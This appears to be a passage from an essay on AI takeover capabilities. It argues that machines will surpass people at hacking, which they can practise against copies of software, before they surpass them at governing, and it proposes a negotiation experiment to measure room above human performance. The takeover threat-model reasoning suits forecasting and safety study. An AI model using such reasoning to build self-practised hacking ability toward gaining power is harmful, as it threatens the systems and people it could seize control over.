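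A takeover needs some abilities that a machine can practise by itself, as it can with Go. It can attack its own copy of a piece of software thousands of times and see at once whether each attack worked, but it has no copy of the planning authority to practise on. If this difference matters as much as it seems to, machines should surpass people at breaking into computers well before they surpass them at governing a town. The jump in Mythos Preview's hacking ability and the slower progress on METR's judgement tasks fit that expectation, though two examples are not much evidence.

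Examiners can look for room to improve on human performance before a superhuman machine exists. For negotiation, they could give experienced buyers and suppliers a practice deal in which each side has a private list of what every term is worth to it. The examiners could use both lists to calculate the highest combined value the two sides could reach. If the best pairs already reached 95% of that value, a machine could hardly improve the deal as a whole, though it might still get a larger share for itself. If they reached only 60%, there would be plenty of room for improvement. The method would be harder to use in real negotiations, where suppliers rarely know exactly what each term is worth to them.
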